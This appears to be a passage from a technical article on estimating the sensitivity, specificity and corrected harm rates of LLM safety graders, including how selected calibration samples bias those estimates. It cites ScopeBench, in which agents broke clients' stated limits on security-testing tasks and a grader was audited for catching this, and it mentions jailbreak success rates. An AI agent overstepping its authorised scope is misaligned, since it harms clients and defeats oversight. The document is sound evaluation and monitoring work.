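A team can compare two graders' sensitivities even if nobody labels the responses that both passed. The total number of harmful responses is unknown, but it is the same for both graders, so it cancels when one sensitivity is divided by the other. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, gives a made-up example with two scans for lung cancer. CT found 26 cancers and MRI found 23, and the 21 patients who were negative on both scans had no biopsy. CT is therefore about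 1.13 times as sensitive as MRI, although both sensitivities are unknown. A team that labels everything either grader flags can tell which one catches more harmful responses, but both may still miss most of them.

### When no unflagged response has a label

With one grader and no labels on its unflagged responses, the Begg and Greenes correction can't be used, because *p*<sub>0</sub> is unknown. The developer can still calculate what each possible value would imply. For the invented grader, with every flag labelled, the results are:

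| Harmful share of unflagged responses | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 1% | 89.4% | 95.9% |
| 2.8% (the true share) | 75.2% | 95.8% |
| 5% | 62.9% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 95.5% |
| 100% | 7.8% | 0% |

If harm is known to be rare among the unflagged responses, specificity is nearly determined, but sensitivity could still take a wide range of values. Assuming only that unflagged responses are no more likely to be harmful than flagged ones raises the lower limit for sensitivity from 7.8% to 11.3%, which is still too low to be useful. A reliable outside estimate of the harm rate would help far more. If 10% of all responses are harmful, the grader caught 752 of the 1,000 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 75.2%.

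Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, calculated similar bounds for ordinary classifiers by assuming first that the classifier was right on every unlabelled item, then that it was wrong on all of them. They judged the bounds too loose to be useful even when only 10% to 30% of the labels were missing, compared with 89% in the example above.

Their alternative is to estimate each unlabelled item's probability of being positive, fill in the labels at random according to those probabilities, and recalculate the results many times. This produces a spread of plausible values instead of two extremes, and it worked well in their experiments with up to 30% of labels missing. But the estimated probabilities must match the real frequencies, and if people have labelled only flagged responses, nobody can check this for the unflagged ones. Using another grader to estimate the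 probabilities would hide any harm that both graders miss.

### When someone removed the borderline items

Reweighting can't correct for borderline responses that a developer removed before drawing the sample, because those responses had no chance of selection. It can even make the estimate worse. On the clear responses alone, the invented grader has a sensitivity of 98.0%. Applying the Begg and Greenes correction to those labels, using the full counts of 1,127 flagged and 8,873 unflagged responses, would raise the estimate to 99.0%.

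If the developer kept the removed responses, it can put bounds on the grader's error rates. The grader flags 660 of the 2,100 removed borderline responses and passes 1,440. Its sensitivity would be 99.2% if it were right about all of them and 21.3% if it were wrong about all of them. Its specificity would be 99.2% and 91.0% in the same two cases. Labelling even a small random sample of the removed responses would narrow these ranges a great deal and allow the usual weighting.

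If the developer kept no record of the excluded items, or wrote the validation items by hand, there is no count of what is missing, so the results can't be scaled up to a larger pool. The measured rates then describe the grader's performance only on the validation set.

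## What a selected calibration set does to corrected harm rates

A grader's flag rate differs from the true harm rate because some flags are wrong and some harmful responses get no flag. Researchers who know how often a grader makes each mistake can estimate the harm rate from its flag rate, and several papers from 2026 recommend this correction. The labelled responses used to measure those mistakes are the calibration set. If that set is skewed, the correction can introduce a much larger error than the one it was meant to remove.

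### Working backwards from the flag rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for the flag rate, *f* = (1 − *c*) + *J*π. With *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and π for the true harm rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is:

π = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-flag rate (1 − *c*), and the denominator is J. The invented grader flags 11.27% of responses, with a false-flag rate of 4.17% and a J of 0.710. The formula gives (11.27% − 4.17%)/0.710, or 10%, which is the true harm rate.

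*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − *c*)/(2 − *s* − *c*) and too low when the true rate is above that threshold. For the invented grader, the threshold is 14.4%.

Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator requires a grader that does better than chance, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a large J. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and a grader catches a fifth of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The grader is 95% accurate, but its J is only 0.19, so a one-point error in its false-flag rate changes the corrected harm rate by about five points.

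Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − π)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of responses the grader has judged, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of safe and harmful responses with human labels. Running the grader on more responses shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 graded responses and 400 random labels, the invented grader's corrected harm rate has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points. Ignoring the grader and reporting the harmful share of those 400 responses would give a margin of 2.9 points.

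Real graders can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Graders must be more accurate when harm is rare. By their formula, if 10% of responses are harmful and sensitivity equals specificity, both must reach about 93% for the correction to be worth using.

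### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the flag rate is from the harm rate in the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate on all responses:

π = *f* − (*f*<sub>cal</sub> − *h*<sub>cal</sub>)

Here *f*<sub>cal</sub> is the share of the calibration set that the grader flags, and *h*<sub>cal</sub> is the share that people label harmful. In random samples of the invented population, these shares average 11.27% and 10%, so PPI subtracts 1.27 points on average and gives 10%.

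A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that sets how much to rely on the grader:

π = *h*<sub>cal</sub> + λ(*f* − *f*<sub>cal</sub>)

With λ at 1, PPI++ is ordinary PPI, and with λ at 0 it uses only the human labels. When the grader has judged far more responses than people have labelled, the best λ is close to the harmful share of flagged responses minus the harmful share of unflagged ones. For the invented grader, that is 66.7% − 2.8%, or about 0.64. If a grader flags harmful and safe responses at about the same rate, the best λ is near zero and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen divides by a number near zero.

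Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. They also showed that for yes-or-no labels, a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. With 400 labels, the invented grader's margin of error is about 2.5 points with PPI and 2.2 with PPI++.

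The gap was far larger in their test on Chatbot Arena, because the graders were poor. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models and labelled 10% of each set, which was fewer than 50 items. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

### When the labels come from a selected sample

Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random sample. The table shows what happens to the invented grader when the sample isn't random and the developer doesn't reweight it. The true harm rate is 10% in every row.

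| Responses that people label | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 75.2% | 95.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Equal numbers of flagged and unflagged | 96.0% | 74.5% | −20.2% | −4.0% | 10.0% |
| All flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest | 98.4% | 53.5% | −67.9% | −11.8% | 10.0% |
| Equal numbers of harmful and safe | 75.2% | 95.8% | 10.0% | 21.6% | 28.9% |
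| Equal numbers of clearly harmful and clearly safe | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 12.9% |

In the second row, the sample makes the grader appear to flag 25.5% of safe responses. At that rate, it would flag about 25.5% of the responses from a completely harmless model. It actually flags only 11.27% of the responses it grades, so the corrected harm rate is negative. The third row has the same problem, with an apparent false-flag rate of 46.5%.

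A developer who sees a harm rate of −20% at least knows that something has gone wrong. But software often replaces impossible values with the nearest possible one. Lee and colleagues do this to the ends of their confidence interval, and a developer who did the same to the estimate would see a harm rate of 0%.

The error is even harder to notice when a developer uses the grader as a pass-or-fail test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the grader's rate. With the invented grader's true error rates, a 5% limit on harm becomes a 7.7% limit on flags. With the rates from the second row, it becomes a 29% limit, so a model with a true harm rate of nearly 35% would pass, leaving aside any allowance for chance.

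PPI++ gives the right answer in the second and third rows because it depends on the share of harmful responses among flagged and unflagged items, and selecting by verdict doesn't bias either share. In these rows it is equivalent to the Begg and Greenes correction. The result reverses in the fourth row, where the researchers picked items by their true label. Sensitivity and specificity are then unbiased, so Rogan–Gladen works, but PPI++ inflates the harm rate almost threefold because half the set is harmful. Ordinary PPI needs a sample that is random with respect to both the verdict and the true label.

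This advantage of PPI++ depends on how the software calculates λ. The formula divides the covariance between labels and verdicts by the variance of the verdicts. If the covariance comes from the labelled sample but the variance comes from all 10,000 responses, the estimate in the second row is −27%. Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability is safer and makes all three methods correct in the second and third rows. Chen and colleagues include such weights in an extension of their method.

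No weighting can correct the last row, because the borderline responses had no chance of selection. The grader seems almost perfect on clear cases, so the corrections barely change the uncorrected rate. The results look reasonable only because that rate happened to be close to the truth for this population.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the weights can matter. It gave eight models security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking the client's stated limits. An automatic check proved violations in 227 of 1,440 runs. A grader built on Claude Sonnet 5 read the other 1,213 and flagged 331. An expert then checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones without seeing the grader's verdicts, and found 14 false flags and no misses.

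Without weighting, those labels give a specificity of 50 out of 64, or 78.1%. Caldwell and colleagues reweighted them to match the grader's actual flag rate, which raised the specificity to 90.5%. The grader flagged 22.7% of the Claude Opus 4.8 runs it read. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers that rate to 14.6% with the reweighted specificity, but to 1.1% with the unweighted one, which would have removed nearly all of the violations the grader found in that model's runs.

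### Why multiplying by precision isn't enough

Some jailbreak researchers use a simpler correction and multiply the attack success rate by the grader's precision. Gao recommends reporting the result beside the raw rate, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it to re-rank attacks. This correction needs labels only on flagged responses, so it can be computed when nobody has labelled the others.

Multiplying the flag rate by the precision gives the share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged. In the notation above, this is π*s*, the true harm rate times the grader's sensitivity. For the invented grader it is 7.5%, because the correction removes the 375 false flags but doesn't add the 248 harmful responses the grader missed. The uncorrected 11.3% is closer to the true 10%.

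Multiplying the flagged rate by the grader's precision works well when the grader misses very little harm. The HarmBench classifier flagged 52.9% of Gao's responses with 83.5% precision, so its corrected rate is 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. But Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 8.4%, and the correction lowers that to 7.9%. If a grader underestimates harm, the correction makes the estimate worse. Gao acknowledges that it doesn't fix low sensitivity, which was the main fault of the three chat models in that study.

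Precision also changes with the harm rate, so a developer can't carry it over to another model. On a model with a harm rate of 5%, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 20% of responses if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Multiplying that share by the old precision would give 16.7%, more than three times the true rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* avoids this second problem by using each attack's own precision. Its corrected ranking is right if the grader catches the same share of harm from every attack. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so the audit can't show whether the grader does this.

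### Using old error rates on a new model

Labelling a new calibration set for every model is expensive, and Rogan–Gladen seems to make it unnecessary. Lee and colleagues prove that a developer can reuse a grader's error rates on a different population as long as

P(flag | true label) is the same in both

The grader must catch the same share of harmful responses, and wrongly flag the same share of safe ones, in the calibration set as in the data being corrected. The share of responses that are harmful can differ between the two. PPI and PPI++ don't allow this difference, because the quantities they carry over depend on how common harm is.

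The table applies labels from a random sample of the original population to two new models. The first produces less harm, but the grader's error rates on it are unchanged. The second gives vaguer and more hedged answers. Of its 10,000 responses, 100 are clearly harmful, 400 borderline harmful, 4,000 borderline safe and 5,500 clearly safe.

| Method | Original population | Less harm, same error rates | Less harm, more borderline responses |
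|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Uncorrected flag rate | 11.3% | 5.6% | 11.9% |
| Multiplied by precision | 7.5% | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| PPI | 10.0% | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| PPI++ | 10.0% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

In the middle column, only Rogan–Gladen gives the right harm rate, and PPI++ does worse than no correction. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the calibration set's accuracy rate while holding the test set's at 50%. The simulation kept the grader's error rates constant by design, so it shows what happens when they are constant but not how often they are.

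The spectrum effect breaks the condition in the last column. The grader treats each kind of response exactly as before, but more responses are borderline, so its sensitivity falls from 75.2% to 67.6% and its false-flag rate rises from 4.2% to 9.0%. The new model is half as harmful as the old one, yet every method in the table rates it as slightly more harmful. The experiments with apologies suggest that a change of style can have the same effect.

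Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of responses and the type of prompt could violate their condition. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining the results. This would help if a program could detect the features that confuse a grader, but a person usually has to judge whether a response is borderline.

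*ScopeBench* gives direct evidence that a grader's error rates can change between sets from the same benchmark. Before the audit, Caldwell and colleagues compared their grader with the majority view of five annotators on 100 earlier runs. The grader's sensitivity was 100% on both sets, but its specificity was 65.4% on the earlier runs and 90.5% in the audit. Eight of its nine false flags on the earlier runs were on cases where one or two annotators had also seen a violation. The audit used one expert instead of five annotators, which may explain part of the difference.

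If Caldwell and colleagues had reused the earlier specificity, the corrected rate would have been negative for six of the eight models. They instead estimated specificity from the audit, but applied that one estimate to every model. The grader flagged 9.3% of the runs it read from Trinity Large Thinking, slightly below the pooled false-flag rate of 9.5%, so the correction treats all 16 flags as mistakes. They may all be mistakes, but the audit had only about a dozen runs per model, too few to confirm it.

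### Comparing two models with shared error rates

Reusing error rates is most tempting when a developer wants to know which of two models is better. If both corrections use the same rates, the false-flag rate cancels and the estimated difference is

π<sub>B</sub> − π<sub>A</sub> = (*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>) / *J*

As long as J is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the uncorrected one. A shared correction therefore can't fix a difference that has the wrong sign, and it makes that difference look larger.

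Fiedler simulated comparisons in which model B was truly five points more accurate than model A. In one set of simulations, the grader's J was 0.3 on model A's answers and between 0.3 and 0.6 on model B's. The bias of the shared correction grew with the difference in J. When J differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly accurate throughout.

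Fiedler then tested the methods on the biology and maths questions mentioned earlier, from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The benchmark has an answer key, so the true difference in accuracy between models is known, although this was not a safety task. Graders saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The shared correction used labels only from Qwen 2.5, which stood in for an existing model, and applied them to Gemma 3 as well. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

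| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The uncorrected comparison already favored Qwen, because the grader accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction then widened that gap by dividing it by Qwen's J of 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but J on Gemma's answers was so low that the interval covered almost every possible difference. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the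 difference, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

The maths result is more worrying in one way, because a check would have given little warning. The shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied, even though the interval for the difference in J included zero, which could be taken as grounds for sharing the error rates. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary for sharing but not sufficient.

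Sharing labels across models doesn't solve the problem for PPI++ either. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses one model's labels to correct another's score, only λ = 1/*J* removes the bias, and the formula then becomes Rogan–Gladen. Comparing the models reliably requires labels from both, and so does checking whether they could have shared a set.

### When the uncorrected rate is safer

The correction can fail even with properly chosen labels if there are too few of them. In the study of film, toy and business recommendations, Ravikumar applied Rogan–Gladen to the share of recommended titles that weren't in the catalogue. For films, the corrected rate was below zero for three of the four models. Ravikumar attributes this to the calibration set, which had only three film titles from outside the catalogue.

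The published figures also suggest a second cause. The grader seems to have made one mistake on 43 film titles, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Subtracting 2.5 points from the four models' uncorrected rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% makes the first three negative. If the grader had judged that title correctly, no rate would have been below zero. Developers who measure rare harm face the same problem whenever the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is about as large as the flag rate.

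No correction based on error rates can help if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a grader, which checked conversations between customers and transaction agents. With a flag rate of zero, Rogan–Gladen gives zero or a negative number, even if the grader missed every defect.

Fiedler cites a 2003 veterinary study by Matthias Greiner, which found that the corrected rate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one. This happens with the invented grader, where the Rogan–Gladen estimate from 400 random labels has a typical error of 1.7 points, while the uncorrected rate is off by about 1.3. PPI++ has a smaller error than either, at 1.1 points.

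The uncorrected rate is therefore the safer main figure when J is small or poorly measured, when the estimated false-flag rate is close to the flag rate, or when the error rates come from a different model and nobody has checked that they still apply. It is also safer when nobody recorded how the labelled responses were chosen, since favouring flagged responses can push the corrected rate below zero. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result and reported the corrected ones as a check, as did Caldwell and colleagues.

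The figure is safer only in the sense that it doesn't depend on a bad calibration set. It is still a flag rate, and a developer who presents it as a harm rate assumes that false flags and misses cancel out. Errors do sometimes cancel out. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large estimated Gemma's lead over Qwen at 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, although it overestimated each model's accuracy by about 39 points.

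## Sampling and labelling designs that give an unbiased figure

A developer who hasn't labelled anything yet can avoid most of these problems by giving every response in the target population a known, non-zero chance of getting a human label.

A simple random sample does this without needing weights, and it also gives a direct estimate of the harm rate. Its weakness is cost. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a developer needs this many harmful responses:

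*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 75% to within 5 points takes 288 harmful responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, people have to label about 2,880 random responses to find that many. At 1% they have to label 28,800, and at 0.1% they have to label 288,000. Calculations that count only the harmful responses leave out most of this work, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* acknowledges about its own cost comparisons.

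A random sample represents only the responses it came from. Next month's traffic may differ substantially from last month's, particularly if people have found new ways to attack the model.

### Sampling by verdict or score

In two-phase sampling, the grader judges every response, and people then label a random share of the responses in each verdict or score group. The developer records these shares and uses them to weight the labels, as described earlier. The table shows how precise the estimates for the invented grader would be with 1,000 labels. The last two columns are standard errors in percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice as large.

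| Labelled responses | Misses found | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 25 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 14 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 200 flagged, 400 just below the threshold, 400 other unflagged | 56 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The even split halves the error in precision because precision depends only on flagged responses, and the split includes 500 of them where the random sample has about 113. It doesn't help sensitivity, because it spends fewer labels on the unflagged responses, where the misses are. If the developer can sample only by verdict, the best mix for estimating sensitivity is 107 flagged responses and 893 unflagged ones. A random sample contains almost exactly that mix anyway. (Scaling the random sample's results to the known number of flags would lower its error from 4.3 points to 3.9.)

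The third row does better because the grader's score indicates which responses are more likely to be misses. The calculation assumes that 1,500 unflagged responses scored just below the threshold and that these include 200 of the 248 misses. A random sample would need at least 1,600 labels to reach the same error.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the score is useless. If the misses were spread evenly over the unflagged responses, the third design would have a standard error of 4.8 points, somewhat larger than the random sample's. A more serious risk is a grader that passes harmful responses with high confidence, as Jev did. Human labellers would find only two or three misses among the 400 low-scoring responses, and each would count as about 18, so the estimate would depend heavily on how many misses happened to be sampled from that group.

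Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the approach on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. They built a crude keyword filter that had an accuracy of nearly 95% but caught only a third of the toxic comments. To measure what the filter missed, they sorted the remaining comments by a separate classifier's score and sampled from each score range. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling, but the worst saved no labels. On six Reddit forums, the estimated saving was between 15% and 42%, although the classifier was trained on a different forum.

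Other studies also find that the gain depends on the details. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a saving of at most 12.9% in a case where the grader predicts human ratings well on one group of items and badly on another. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulates audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 labels, a plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping reduced the error to 2.5 points when larger groups got more labels, but raised it to 4.6 when every group got the same number.

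### Using early labels to place the later ones

The best allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to

*N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is its harmful share. This rule, known as Neyman allocation, puts labels where there are many responses and the answer is uncertain. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample in each group, estimate *p* from it, and distribute the remaining labels accordingly. On Reddit they used eight groups with 50 pilot labels each. With too many groups, the pilot labels use up the budget.

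A pilot can also miss a group's harmful responses entirely. In the third design above, 0.65% of the low-scoring responses are harmful, and a pilot of 50 would find none of them 72% of the time. The formula would then give that group no more labels, even though it contains a fifth of the misses. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary harmful response and one imaginary safe one to each pilot before applying the formula. A developer should also set the rule and the total budget beforehand, because labelling until the sensitivity looks good biases the figure upward.

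One option in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* is to skip the pilot and use the grader's own confidence to decide which items to label. This needs fewer labels, but it assigns few of them to items the grader confidently gets wrong.

Lee and colleagues have a different adaptive method for the Rogan–Gladen correction. They start with about ten safe and ten harmful calibration items, then choose how many more of each to add. For the invented grader, their formula gives about three safe items per harmful one, whereas a random sample has nine. The method works best when many labelled responses already exist, because nobody knows which responses are harmful before labelling them.

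Some researchers deliberately give up unbiasedness. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the responses and chooses the one on which the grader's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with those models on the full set. People then label only that subset. Across 15 sets of human ratings, mostly of summaries and stories, this reduced the average error in the estimated correlation between the grader and people by 18.7% and needed about a third fewer labels than random selection.

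In individual trials, though, the method beat random selection only 54% of the time. It also relies on other models to show which subsets are typical, which is risky in safety grading because several models can miss the same harm. The comparison in *Metric Match* is unfair to stratified sampling, because the researchers drew equal numbers of items from each score range and then calculated agreement without reweighting.

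### Reusing a labelled pool

When labels already exist and the grader is expensive to run, a developer can run it on only some of the labelled responses. The grader might be a large model that reads long agent transcripts, for example. The medical equivalent is the nested case–control study, which takes its cases and controls from one defined group of known size.

Biesheuvel and colleagues tested the design on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. All of them had the reference scan, which found clots in 289. The researchers then used the blood test results of only those 289 and an equal number of randomly chosen patients without a clot. In that sample, 60% of positive blood tests came from patients with a clot. Counting each patient without a clot 3.48 times, to restore the original proportions, lowered this to 30%, the same as in the full group. An ordinary case–control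 study can't make this correction because nobody knows how large a population the controls represent.

The nested design gives correct results for the pool, but those results reflect any flaws in the pool. If a developer built the pool from flagged responses or discarded the disputed ones, even a careful sample will reproduce those selection effects.

### Keeping a challenge set separate

Random samples rarely include unusual failures. If a kind of harmful response occurs once in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Developers therefore also need a challenge set, made up of cases chosen because the grader might misclassify them. It could include responses that refuse a harmful request and then help with it anyway, harmless answers that contain many alarming words, and copies of harmful responses with an apology added.

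A challenge set can show that a grader has a weakness and whether a new version has fixed it, but not how often the weakness matters, because the chance of selecting each item is unknown. Combining its results with those from a random sample gives a number with no clear meaning. Suppose the invented grader catches 75 of the 100 harmful responses in a random sample and 80 of 200 harmful challenge items. The combined sensitivity is 52%, and it would be different if someone had written 50 challenge items instead of 200.

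### Who labels, and what they can see

Annotators should not see the grader's verdict or score, which model wrote the response, or which group the developer sampled it from. Shuffling the responses helps, because annotators who receive all the flagged ones first will soon notice the pattern. In the blood clot study, the person doing the scan didn't know the result of the blood test. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which validated graders of scientific answers, used a fixed script to draw the sample and gave its experts sheets that omitted the model's identity and the grader's label.

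Blinding doesn't hide the mix of responses from annotators. In the sample split evenly between flagged and unflagged responses, 35% are harmful, compared with 10% in the population. Annotators who see harm that often may start to apply a different standard.

Extra annotators reduce random labelling mistakes, which distort results most when harm is rare. If each annotator mislabels 5% of responses, taking the majority of three labels reduces the error rate to 0.7% and raises the invented grader's measured sensitivity from 52.4% to 70.8%. Having two people label every response and a third label only those on which they disagree gives the same result with about 2.1 labels per response. The third label depends on disagreement between people, not on disagreement with the grader, so this doesn't introduce the bias of discrepant analysis.

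Extra labels are most useful where each response has a large weight. In the third design above, one safe response mislabelled as harmful in the low-scoring group would add about 18 nonexistent misses to the estimate. A second annotator should check every response in such a group, because rechecking only those labelled harmful would leave harmful responses mislabelled as safe uncorrected. Adding annotators will not correct a mistake that they all tend to make.

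### Clustering by prompt

The sample-size formula assumes that the labelled responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If each prompt contributes *m* responses whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger than the formula implies by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The balanced set in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had about 27 responses per prompt. If the within-prompt correlation ρ were 0.2, its 2,746 responses would give about as much information as 440 independent ones. For the same number of labels, a developer learns more from many prompts with one or two responses each than from a few prompts with dozens. A developer who bootstraps confidence intervals should resample whole prompts with all their responses.

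This is especially hard with AI agents, because good tasks take a lot of work to write. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested graders partly on transcripts of agents trying to order DNA. Seven models made ten runs each, but there were only six tasks. More runs would show more precisely how the graders handle those six tasks, but would add almost no information about how they would handle new ones.

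### Separate labels for each model and attack

Comparing models reliably requires labelled outputs from each model, as Fiedler's biology test showed, and comparing types of attack requires them from each type. If 10% of outputs are harmful, estimating a grader's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points on each of ten models would take about 28,800 labels on randomly sampled outputs.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used a smaller sample of 15 answers from each of nine models for each score that it validated. The researchers spread the answers across the grader's range of scores, and they state that the figures describe the validation sample rather than typical agreement on the benchmark. Taking equal numbers prevents one model from dominating the overall figure, but 15 answers are too few to judge a grader on any one model. If the grader were right on 12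 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 55% to 93%.

### Keeping tuning items out of the test

Developers usually try several instructions before choosing one, and the best score can be partly luck. If 20 instructions all had a true accuracy of 93%, the best score among them on 400 responses could average more than 95%. This inflation is smaller when the instructions make similar mistakes, but the final figure should still come from responses that weren't used to choose the instruction. Those responses should also come from different prompts, since an instruction tuned on one answer to a prompt may do unusually well on another answer to the same prompt.

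Dev and colleagues had few expert labels for their RAND report, so they used language models to create practice data. One model wrote a response meant to earn a particular score, another model scored it, and the researchers kept the response only if that score matched the intended one. They used this data to tune the grading instructions automatically, then tested the graders on separate human-labelled sets, including the 596 HarmBench responses.

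On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 10% of the scoring scale with a plain instruction and 47% with the tuned instruction. Tuning slightly increased the error for the other four models. Dev and colleagues suspect that tuning fitted the instructions too closely to the artificial data. The matching rule may have contributed, because keeping only the responses on which two models agree tends to remove borderline cases. They might not have noticed the problem if they had measured accuracy on the practice data instead.

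The researchers also added up the three annotators' yes-or-no HarmBench labels to get a score from 0 to 3, which keeps more information than a majority vote. A response that divided the annotators therefore stayed in the test with a score of 1 or 2.

### Modelling where graders and people disagree

A single agreement figure can't show whether a grader is too strict in general or only with certain models. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression framework that separates these possibilities. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. For yes-or-no harm labels, a simple version would be:

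log-odds("harmful") = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>grader</sub> + β<sub>model</sub> + β<sub>prompt</sub> + β<sub>grader, model</sub>

Human annotators count as graders here. The term β<sub>grader</sub> measures how readily each grader labels a response "harmful", while β<sub>model</sub> and β<sub>prompt</sub> account for some models and prompts producing more harm than others. The last term shows whether a grader grades one model's responses differently from another's, for example by favouring a model from its own family. Researchers can add other features, such as response length.

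The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. It can also treat individual graders as members of a group, such as humans or language models, and use data from the whole group to stabilize the estimates for graders with few labels. Grouping the evaluated models in the same way would be a reasonable compromise when a developer can collect only a few dozen labels for each.

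In one example, Dubois and colleagues simulated scores from 1 to 10 on answers to four questions. People and graders agreed less than they would by chance. The regression showed that people gave consistently higher scores, and agreement improved greatly once the researchers removed that constant difference. A developer could fix such a grader by shifting its scale, but this would not fix random disagreement. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how often real graders have these faults.

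In safety grading, the simple version of the regression can hide errors because false flags and misses offset each other. They roughly do for the invented grader, so its β<sub>grader</sub> would be small. A developer can avoid this by using the regression to predict the grader's flag from the human label and the other features, which gives a sensitivity and a specificity for each kind of response. If people labelled some verdicts or scores more often than others, the regression also needs the sampling weights.

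### When the definition of harm is unclear

All of these designs take the meaning of "harmful" as given. The table shows the invented grader's true results under three definitions, with the same responses and verdicts in every row.

| What counts as harmful | Harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clearly harmful responses | 4% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 34.8% |
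| The borderline harmful ones as well | 10% | 75.2% | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| The borderline safe ones as well | 25% | 42.1% | 99.0% | 93.3% |

A random sample with perfectly consistent annotators could produce any of these rows, depending on the annotators' instructions. More labels would give the developer a more precise estimate under whichever definition the instructions set. If the instructions are vague, each annotator may apply a different definition, and a majority vote then produces an unintended mixture of them.

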